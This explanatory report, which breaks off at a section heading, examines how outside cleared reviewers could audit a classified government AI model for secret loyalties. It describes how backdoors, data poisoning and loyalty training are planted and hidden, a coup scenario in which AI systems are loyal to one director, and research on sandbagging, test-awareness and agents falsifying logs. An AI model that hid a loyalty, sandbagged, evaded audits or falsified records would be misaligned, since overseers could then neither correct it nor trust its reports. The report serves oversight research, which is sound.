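# Independent Cleared Review of a Classified National AI Model

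## Why would a classified national model need reviewers from outside the program?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Most publicly known frontier models come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to them. A government could also build or take control of such a model and keep its details or existence secret, making it a classified national model. The program is the government organization, including its contractors, that trains and runs the model.

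The program would mostly be guarding a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model behaves as its trainers want, and anyone who holds them can run the model, study it and train it further. But nobody can read a model's aims from its weights the way a programmer reads a rule from a line of code. The people who control the training can therefore give the model a secret purpose and hand it to colleagues who will see only a helpful assistant.

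If the leaders of a national program did this on their own behalf, very few people outside it could notice, and secrecy rules largely determine who those people are.

### How secrecy shuts out the usual checks

In the United States, a security clearance is an official finding that a person is fit to handle secrets up to a certain level: Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. To see a particular secret, the holder must also have a "need-to-know", which means someone in charge of the information has agreed that the holder's job requires it. Special access programs add their own lists of admitted people and their own handling rules, and in some cases even the program's existence is secret. A Top Secret clearance alone doesn't entitle an engineer at another agency to enter one. The officials who run the program, or their superiors, generally control the list. This is a problem for anyone hoping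 to inspect a national model, because the body under inspection has a large say in who the inspectors are.

Anyone with an account can question a commercial model and post its strange answers. Journalists follow up, and academics run experiments and publish the results. A classified model has no public accounts, and a reporter who wants to write about it needs a source willing to risk prison.

The courts are not much help either. Judges rule only on disputes that someone brings, and a plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury. A person harmed by a secret model will rarely know about the harm. If that person does sue, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out, which sometimes ends the case. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request government records, exempts properly classified ones.

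That leaves Congress, whose members need no clearance because of their office, though need-to-know still limits what they see in practice. For the most closely held defense programs, the Secretary of Defense can waive the normal reports and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. Only about eight of the 535 members would then be informed, and few of them could tell a well-trained model from a tampered one.

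Forethought, a nonprofit that researches the effects of advanced AI, describes two more losses in its mid-2026 post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. The first is oversight by the companies that supply models to governments. These companies are badly placed to police how officials use the models, partly because contracts often forbid them to retain any data. The second is the check provided by the government's own staff. Soldiers and civil servants sometimes refuse or slow down an unlawful order, as several South Korean commanders did during the constitutional crisis of 2024. This check has always worked inside classified programs too, because the people who might refuse already work there, but it weakens as AI systems take over their jobs.

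### What a model might hide

A hidden objective is any goal that someone trains into a model and conceals from the people who use or test it. The least subtle kind is a systematic slant. For instance, officials might ask a model to summarize their policy options and never learn that its trainers taught it to put one party's preferred options first.

A backdoor is narrower. It is hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, recounts a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models they called "sleeper agents" to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told that it was 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have passed those models. Simple attempts to train the trigger away failed, and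 the models learned to hide their reasoning instead. A surprisingly small number of doctored documents in the training data can plant such a trigger.

A secret loyalty is a hidden objective to advance a particular person's or group's interests whenever the chance arises, with no trigger needed. The Foundation's example is a model that analyzes intelligence and goes "blind" when the evidence would incriminate the person it favors. Finding any of this afterwards is hard, and auditors who can only question a model have done badly at it in experiments.

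Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how much harm could follow. It starts from the observation that even dictators have needed people to serve as soldiers and run ministries, and those people can refuse. AI systems able to replace them would remove that dependence in three ways. A leader could have the systems openly trained to obey that leader above all, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. Someone could build a secret loyalty into the systems. Or a few people could keep the best AI tools for strategy, hacking and weapons design for themselves.

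Forethought illustrates the mixture with an invented national project. In 2030 the US government brings frontier AI development together in "Project Prometheus" under one director, who gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to the director. Each generation of these systems builds loyalty to the director into the next. Outside testers don't detect the loyalty because the project's AI is more advanced than anything they can test it with. The military deploys the resulting systems, and combat robots eventually surround the White House.

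The villain in that scenario is the head of the project, not the president, which fits Forethought's view that leaders of AI projects are the most likely source of secret loyalties. A president might not need a secret loyalty, because as commander-in-chief he or she could openly insist that military systems put presidential orders first, and could give respectable reasons. But the difference between open and secret loyalty is smaller in a classified program, because an instruction that fifty people inside the program know about is still hidden from Congress, the courts and the voters who will choose the next president.

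None of this is a quantified forecast. Forethought was writing about AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, and judged that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model would have been very difficult at that time, because it took a lot of technical work by people who might notice what they were doing. Automating AI research removes many of those people, and classification removes others. The lesser harms don't require a robot army, since an official engaged in misconduct would benefit from a model that reliably overlooked it.

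### The conflict of interest

The Foundation for American Innovation's argument is about which hidden objectives an agency would want to find if it tested models before officials relied on them.

If a model secretly favors the company that made it or a foreign state, the executive branch is the victim and has strong reason to look for the bias. Military technical teams do not want an adversary's backdoor in a targeting system, and no president wants government memos tilted toward a contractor's interests. Testing by the executive's own people should work reasonably well in these cases.

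If the model is secretly loyal to the president, or to an official close to the president, the testers work for the person it favors. Reporting the loyalty would embarrass someone who can end their careers, and nobody would complain if they missed it. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that every institution now in a position to evaluate frontier models for the government is in the executive branch: the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the red teams of individual agencies, which attack systems to find their faults. Most private auditors can only query a model, and a company's invitation to test its product doesn't give them access to a classified program.

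The executive also has the means to plant in a model the things it would not look for. It is a large buyer of AI, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier companies, each worth up to $200 million. It also grants or withholds export licenses for chips, enforces antitrust law, and decides which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. Firms that depend on a regulator learn to guess what the regulator would like, so no official has to ask for anything improper. The access that lets officials test a model's behavior also lets them shape it.

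The Foundation wrote with company-built models in mind. The argument needs fewer steps when the government trains the model itself, because there is no company to pressure and there are no company engineers who might object or resign in public. The program's leaders give the training instructions, and their superiors receive the test results.

The evidence suggests only that an administration might be tempted to plant a loyalty in an AI model. The Foundation's main precedent is the Biden White House's pressure on social media platforms to take down posts during the pandemic. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding the constitutional question. The Foundation cites no case of an administration planting a loyalty in an AI model. A successful attempt would have gone undetected,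 so the lack of known cases is weak evidence either way.

It is also fair to object that the executive branch is not one person. Agencies are rivals, career officials outlast presidents, and some officials would gladly expose a colleague. But their independence depends on keeping their jobs. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leadership and the cutting of a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Both agencies have roles in testing frontier models. Executive branch testers might well discover that a model was loyal to their own chief, but it would be unwise to rely on them alone.

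### The case for leaving review to the executive

The best objection to outside review is that voters choose a president partly so that the government will carry out that president's policies. A model that follows lawful presidential orders is doing what a good civil servant does. The Foundation accepts that any administration should review the models it deploys and may hold views about how they behave. Forethought also accepts that leaders have legitimate authority and that it is often unclear what an AI system should do. Laws, orders and ethical norms conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal. If a panel of cleared engineers settled such questions by passing or failing a model, it would be making policy without having been elected to do so.

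This is a good argument against letting reviewers decide whom a model should obey, but it does not justify hiding the model's loyalties from them. A president with the right to give an order has no obvious need to hide from a cleared reviewer that the model will follow it. Winning an election also does not entitle a president to the model's loyalty after leaving office, which a model loyal to the person rather than the presidency would provide. So the reviewer can simply ask whether the model has aims that the program has not disclosed. If the disclosed aims are alarming, the reviewer can report them to Congress, whose members are also elected.

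Outside review also has practical drawbacks. It takes time, and every additional person with access to the weights is another route by which a rival state might steal them. Forethought's policy post acknowledges the danger of delay: "Protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could itself attract attackers. These drawbacks are reasons to keep the reviewers few and their deadlines short, but they would justify having no outside reviewer only if the danger of a hidden loyalty were negligible.

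### What exists in December 2026

As far as the public record shows, no government has announced a classified frontier model of its own. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a special access program can keep its own existence secret. In its 2026 post, Forethought still treats a government-controlled project as hypothetical. By April 2025, however, a congressional commission and others had called for a Manhattan Project for AI, as Forethought noted in its work on coups. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralizing development unless other risks require it, and to design any central project so that nobody could use it for a coup. It wants those designs ready early because a government in a crisis tends to adopt whatever plan already exists.

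As far as the public can see, governments today use company-built models for secret work. Anthropic's Claude, for example, was reportedly used in the American raid against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help choose targets in the war with Iran. The American policies of 2026 are mainly about such models.

The central document is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under section 3, officials develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Developers' participation is voluntary, and the order expressly provides no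 authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Trump had rejected a stronger draft on May 21 because he was concerned that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". According to the technology news site The Next Web, that draft included a mandatory 90-day review and gave the government formal authority to evaluate models.

The order's benchmark measures hacking ability rather than hidden loyalties. If a model were loyal to one official but mediocre at hacking, the NSA would have no reason under the order to designate it.

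The review has been less voluntary in practice than on paper. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) considers reviewing frontier models before release reasonable in principle, but describes a process driven by government pressure and the companies' calculation that resisting would be worse for them. Its first weeks included a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models through an export control order. About 100 organizations had approved early access, under criteria that nobody outside had seen. Days after the signing, officials also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models.

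Officials finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline, a White House official said (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials had no plans to publish it, and only a select group of companies would know the details (Forlini, 2026). More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked for its release (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). On September 1 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under FOIA for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

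The government answered on October 30 by withholding all 30 records, a total of 60 pages by its own index, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). They include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31, which the government withheld partly under the exemption for national security secrets. That seems inconsistent with an August account, Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), which described the benchmarks and thresholds as classified but the framework itself as merely unpublished. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds. If the government withholds seven pages about a voluntary arrangement with private companies, outsiders can't count on FOIA to produce the training records of a secret national model.

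Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies. The memorandum is more relevant here than the order because it covers how a model behaves once the government is using it. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires adopted systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to operate within the law. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to government, agencies must ensure that no vendor or adversary can disable or modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval. The memorandum also prohibits AI that embeds ideological bias or carries out unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible at every level.

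These protections are sensible, but nearly all of them guard against companies and foreign powers. The rule on vendors permits alterations that federal officials know about and approve. The ban on bias does bind the government, but the people answerable for it are in the chain of command. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) notes that another provision directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. This gives the executive branch more leverage over the firms that build the models.

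The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on October 4. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) describes its first official meeting, on October 15, which began a period ending in mid-February 2027. The members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its subjects, and discussed no new laws or rules. The group is also building a system for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents. No comparable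 system is under discussion for a model that the government might run itself, and everyone involved answers to the president.

An outside reviewer of a national model would need three things that no one in these arrangements has. The first is access, which means admission to the program and enough contact with the weights and training records to find what questioning would miss. The second is some power to block use of the model, so that the program cannot start using it while the reviewer is still asking for documents. The third is protection from removal, because the officials with the most to fear from a bad report may also be able to fire the reviewer, cut the review's budget or cancel the reviewer's clearance.

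## What can a reviewer with the weights find that questioning the model would miss?

A program could meet a demand for outside review by offering the reviewer a terminal and unlimited questions. This is black-box access, in which the reviewer sends the model inputs and sees only its outputs. White-box access lets the reviewer inspect the weights and the model's internal activity, and usually retrain copies. A program has good security reasons to prefer black-box access, so anyone who asks for more should be able to show that it finds more. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by hiding objectives in models and sending people or AI agents to look for them. Their results favor deeper access, but reading the weights has helped less than one might expect, and often less than searching the training data or retraining copies.

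### What the reviewer is looking for

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse at its work, and ordinary performance tests should reveal it. Subversion makes a model serve the attacker through a systematic bias, a backdoor or a secret loyalty.

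Bias is the easiest of these to catch, because asking the model about politics often enough will reveal it. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a secret loyalty in a model clever enough to scheme for its beneficiary and adapt to avoid discovery. They judged that models could not yet do this but might soon. The attacker could use the same method as for a simple backdoor, and the difference would come from the model's own ability.

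Outsiders can plant poisoned text on the public web, but a developer's filters may catch it. Insiders have a better chance of poisoning a model because they can study the filters and access the later stages of training, where developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Banerjee and Aarne count executives among the dangerous insiders because executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews.

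### How an audit proceeds

An auditor usually starts by probing the model's behavior with direct questions, invented scenarios and tricks. For example, the auditor can write the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue ("prefilling"), or have it write the user's side of the conversation. The tricks work because training a model to keep a secret as an assistant doesn't always teach it to keep the secret in other roles.

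An auditor who has the training data can use software to search it for suspicious examples. Another AI model can read far more of it than a person could and rate how worrying each document looks.

As a model processes each word, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which a reviewer with the weights can read. A single number rarely stands for a single idea, because the model uses the same numbers to represent many ideas. To separate the ideas, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list from a few entries in a very large dictionary of "features". Because only a few features are active at once, people can often name the idea one represents, such as "AI regulation". The reviewer can then look for active features that nothing in the conversation explains.

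A probe is simpler. The auditor collects activations from, say, honest and deceptive answers, and fits a rule *s = w·a + c*, where *a* is the list of activations and *w* and *c* are numbers chosen to separate the two groups. A high score *s* on a new answer suggests deception. Because the auditor needs labeled examples first, a probe is only useful for finding something the auditor already has in mind.

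The last method is to retrain a copy of the model and watch what changes. A model with a concealed ability or habit may show it after very little training, whereas a model that never had it must learn it from scratch.

### Did the weights or the training data do the work?

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden objective in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Samuel Marks and colleagues in March 2025, describes the best-known game. Their model was a reward hacker, which pursued high scores from the system that grades its answers instead of doing what its users wanted. They planted this objective using documents that described the behavior, and also trained the model to conceal it.

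Three of the four teams found the objective. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, auditors succeeded only when they had both the weights and the training data, and the team that could only query the model failed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but direct interrogation under realistic conditions never did.

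The winning teams had both the weights and the data, and only one team had neither, so we can't tell from the game which of the two mattered or whether the fourth team was just unlucky. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyze data and use interpretability tools. Internal activity can at least supply a lead, as in one example where the agent saw signs in the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing it.

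Lamerton and Roger's own experiment is closer to the danger in a national model. They trained versions of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. They showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1% of conversations where the user's views favored a different politician.

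Questioning almost always failed to reveal the secret loyalty. All five techniques had a 0% detection rate when the auditor knew only that a loyalty might exist, and also when the auditor knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the highest detection rate for any technique on any model was 17%, and many of the rates were still zero.

Inspecting the training data revealed the poisoning much sooner. Lamerton and Roger asked a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for how concerning they were. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven top-rated conversations came from the poisoned set. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations did, which would still be enough to start an investigation. They didn't try white-box methods on these models, though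 they suspect that probes might work.

A careful attacker would use much less poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor in every model, while 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A reviewer who sampled 100 documents from that text would almost certainly miss the poisoned ones, so the search has to cover all of it.

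But the backdoor in that experiment was crude, since the trigger phrase only made the model produce gibberish. Subtler behavior seems to take more data. Lamerton and Roger could install a fixed trigger phrase with fewer than 1,000 examples, but they needed about 60,000 conversations to train the model to be loyal to the politician. If this holds for frontier models, the objectives that matter most would also leave the most evidence in the data. However, Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which poisoned examples got past an AI judge that had been given an exact description of the attack. On this evidence, a data search is the best single tool, provided the program hands over the real data and its engineers haven't disguised the poisoned examples.

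### AuditBench: a poor showing for reading the internals

Researchers can't run games with human teams very often, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test for AI auditors, *AuditBench*. They planted one of 14 behaviors in each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the copies learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the copies not to confess.

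An AI investigator examined each target model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of attempts succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a helper model to write many varied fragments of raw text for the target to continue, without chat formatting. Similar tools for writing the user's turns and for prefilling the target's replies reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

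The white-box tools did worse than these three. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, and a technique that pushes the model's activations toward "honesty" cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then admitted to faults they didn't have. On one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the investigator's score from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, though two black-box tools reached 15 in 16. In another case, the features pointed to the right area, programming contests, but the investigator didn't work out that the model was cheating on code tests. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Success on those models averaged 22.2% across the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

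*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also reports that current tools for reading a model's internals give AI auditors no clear gains.

A terminal still isn't quite enough, because AuditBench's "black-box" tools go beyond an ordinary chat window. The investigator had to make the model continue raw text or speak as the user, and a terminal's software could easily block both. A reviewer who holds the weights can run the model in any format. AuditBench also didn't let the investigator use the target's training data or retrain the target, and those methods did best elsewhere.

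### What retraining a copy can reveal

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A program might want its model to sandbag if the reviewer's job included measuring dangerous abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were decoys that did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

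The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three innocent models. The probes detected signs of deception in a sandbagging model, but they also responded to the decoys' odd behavior. With 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, the team classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

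Despite that poor score, retraining a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance every time. The same retraining sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been. This matters a lot to a reviewer who wants to accuse someone, but hardly at all to one who wants to know what a model can do, because the retrained copy shows that either way. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password lock may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own reasoning.

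Reviewers testing a model's abilities can train it on correct answers, but nobody has such answers for loyalty. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) describes the newest attempt to get around this. Reviewers write blatant examples of a behavior they suspect and train a copy of the model on them, allowing only a small random share of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behavior learns it quickly under this restriction, while a model without it struggles. If too many parameters can change, every model learns the behavior, and if too few can, none does. Letting between 3% and 25% of them change usually worked.

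Restricted retraining, which lets only some of a model's parameters change, was first tested on five small models. Each had a bad habit that appeared only when its instructions implied that nobody would check the answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from clean ones, but restricted retraining distinguished all five. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the unmodified original, using examples that were only related to the planted behavior. The method also worked on a habit that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6, a recent open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of its parameters free, the model reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced for this behavior, and 0% for two comparison behaviors.

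The method requires a guess about the behavior but not knowledge of the trigger, which auditors usually lack. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. Their seven AuditBench models did not include the one that favors Russia, so the method's value against secret loyalties is still unproven. But I expect guessing to be easier in a national program than elsewhere, because few people there are in a position to plant a loyalty.

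 A reviewer could write examples of devotion to the president, the program's director and a dozen other officials, and test each in turn.

### What no audit can rule out

Better tools may come, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves limits that apply to every practical tool. In the paper, a classifier *h* sorts inputs into two groups, +1 and −1. A dishonest trainer produces a tampered version *h̃* and a secret key. Anyone with the key can alter an input *x* very slightly, into *x′*, so that *h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)*. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h̃* from an honestly trained classifier noticeably better than by guessing.

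The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to hide a backdoor in any classifier from a black-box audit. It assumes only that nobody can forge a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. The tampered model misbehaves when its input carries a valid signature, so an auditor who can only question the model can't find even one input that exposes the backdoor. An auditor with the weights might notice the machinery that checks signatures. This is the strongest argument in principle for white-box access, because no amount of questioning can be enough.

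The second theorem is more troubling because it covers auditors who have the weights and all the training data. It applies to a simple model that computes many terms of the form cos(2π(*g·x + b*)), where each *g* is a list of random numbers and *b* is a random offset, and then takes a weighted vote. The dishonest trainer picks each *g* so that its product with the secret key *k* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to the input therefore shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign and the verdict flips. Without the key, distinguishing these numbers from random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

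The second theorem covers only networks with a single layer of random features, which are very different from a frontier language model. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues extend a similar guarantee to modern image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, one of whom works at an NSA laboratory, built the 2022 version of the backdoor with ordinary scientific software and found no statistical trace of it, as described in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only if training ends with a cryptographic scrambling step that Choudhary and colleagues call impractical. These results don't give a plotter a ready-made undetectable loyalty for a frontier model, but they don't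 rule one out.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process instead of the finished model. The backdoor in their second theorem depends on rigged random numbers, so a verifier could supply those numbers or demand proof that the trainer drew them fairly. They admit that this helps only when the trainer provides nothing but computing power, but a national program would also choose the data and the training method.

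### Laboratory secrets and state secrets

Taylor and colleagues note that frontier models can already recognize some tests and behave differently during them. A program could exploit this by training its model to misbehave only on the classified network where officials use it. A reviewer who could only question the model at a special terminal would never see the behavior. A reviewer with the weights could imitate the real setting with genuine case files and repeat the same test with small changes.

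Planted objectives may also differ from real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training leaves readable traces, which may make their models easier to audit than a model whose aims came from its whole training. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some test models had lost part of their general ability in training, and that one simple method of reading internal activity worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original. Damaged test models may therefore have the opposite effect, making that method look worse than it is. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how to evaluate such tools, also calls it unclear whether success in auditing games carries over to behavior that nobody planted.

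The more serious difference for a national model is the opponent, since the red teams in these experiments had modest resources and had to follow rules. A state program could run every published auditing tool on its own model and keep training until the tools found nothing. It could give the reviewer cleaned-up data. It could also hand over an honest model and use another one, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap. They propose signing a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the weights, at each stage of development, so that a reviewer can confirm that the model under test is the model in use.

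The reviewer has some advantages too. A reviewer who keeps a copy of the weights can re-examine them with each new tool, so a plotter must hide the loyalty even from methods invented after training ended. Disguising the data and logs also requires people, any of whom might reveal the plot.

### What a clean report would mean

Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion that the model has a hidden objective, and the audit never flags a model without one. If the audit would catch 58% of hidden objectives, AuditBench's best overall rate, a clean report lowers the suspicion to about 4.5%. At the 22% average for the hardest models, it falls only to 8%. Both detection rates are optimistic, because AuditBench's investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Assuming no false positives is also optimistic, as shown by the results for the three models without hidden objectives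 in the British game. False positives become important if the reviewer can block deployment.

A clean report based only on black-box questioning would justify believing that the model has no blatant political slant and no bad habit that shows up in ordinary use. It would be almost no evidence against a loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger planted. A clean report would be much stronger evidence if the reviewer had searched all the training data, confirmed that it was the data actually used, and retrained copies against a list of likely beneficiaries. That would make a clumsy or hurried plot unlikely, but it would not rule out a patient one by people who controlled all of training and knew how the reviewer would look for it.

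## What would the reviewer have to be given, and how could it be given safely?

A program could agree to outside review and still defeat it by withholding a single item. Without the training data, the reviewer would lose the best search tool. Even with the data and the weights, the reviewer could spend months examining a model that no official uses. The rules for a review therefore need to list what the program must hand over and where the reviewer may examine it. Most published lists come from proposals for auditing AI companies, which are less able to hide things than a state is.

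### What the program would have to hand over

The reviewer needs the final weights and the model's unedited written reasoning. A reviewer who can only chat with the model cannot measure how much its behavior depends on noticing a test. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When the experimenters deleted the passages in which the model speculated about being tested, its rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. A tester who could not edit the reasoning would have seen only the lower figure. Apollo suggests that outside evaluators should normally get whatever access the developer's own evaluators had. That would be a useful default for a national program too, because the program could not then claim that a method its own staff use is too dangerous to share.

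Earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, let the reviewer find out when a suspicious behavior first appeared and what the model was learning at the time. The American government's current voluntary review doesn't seem to collect them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally keep a checkpoint from every step of training, but they expect this to require too much storage. The reviewer also can't simply repeat the training and compare the results, because two runs on the same data rarely produce identical weights.

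The training data is of little use without the code that selected it. Filters select which documents the model learns from, and scoring programs determine which of its answers are rewarded. A scoring program could teach the model a loyalty by giving slightly higher scores to answers that favor its director, and no document in the data would look wrong. Banerjee and Aarne also want a log of every change to the data, and a test in which someone plants known bad documents to see whether the filters catch them.

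The reviewer should also get a version of the model without refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, want such versions mainly for measuring the most a model can do. They would also help the reviewer search for loyalties. If a reviewer asks the ordinary model to help two different officials seize power, it will probably refuse both, and the reviewer won't learn which one it would prefer to help.

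A program might allow the reviewer to inspect the weights but forbid changing them, even in a copy. That would rule out retraining, the method that most reliably restored hidden abilities in the British sandbagging game. A shortage of computing power would have much the same effect. But a program can't make up for withheld access by allowing more queries or computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied their access to the audited model, number of queries and size. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive in telling whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or substituted its answer to another question. The audited models were simple classifiers,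 so the exact trade-offs won't carry over to a frontier model, but a dishonest program could well substitute answers in this way.

Usage logs record what officials ask the model to do and how it responds. The reviewer needs them to build realistic tests and to find misbehavior that has already happened. The logs also need protection from tampering. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small experiments. A national program should immediately copy its logs to storage that neither its staff nor the model can alter.

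The reviewer can learn from interviews which records to ask for. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data it supplied. In a classified program these interviews must be private, because an engineer is unlikely to describe a strange order while a supervisor listens. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a set of proposals for a US government project, suggests that a representative could argue the case of an engineer who wants to stay anonymous.

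Finally, the program must tell the reviewer about every model it has. There is some precedent for showing outsiders unreleased models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend checking that a list of models is complete through compute accounting, which compares the work a developer reports with the work its chips could have done. If declared training and daily use account for only 70% of the available chip-hours, the reviewer asks about the rest. This could expose a second frontier model if the program has declared all its chips, but it would miss a retraining as small as the one Lamerton and Roger used to plant a loyalty.

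Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, graded by how much deception the auditor could withstand. At the first level, the auditor has black-box access and mostly takes the company's word. The second adds months of work and samples of the training records, but the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively lying. The third, with white-box access to every model and continuous monitoring, should catch most concealment. Only the fourth is meant to catch a rich and determined cheat, and it requires several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the fourth level infeasible but thought it might become possible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

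A state program determined to hide something would be that sort of cheat. Until the technology improves, the reviewer's best defense is a rule that Brundage and colleagues borrow from financial auditing, under which an organization's unjustified refusal of access counts against it.

### Is this the model that officials use?

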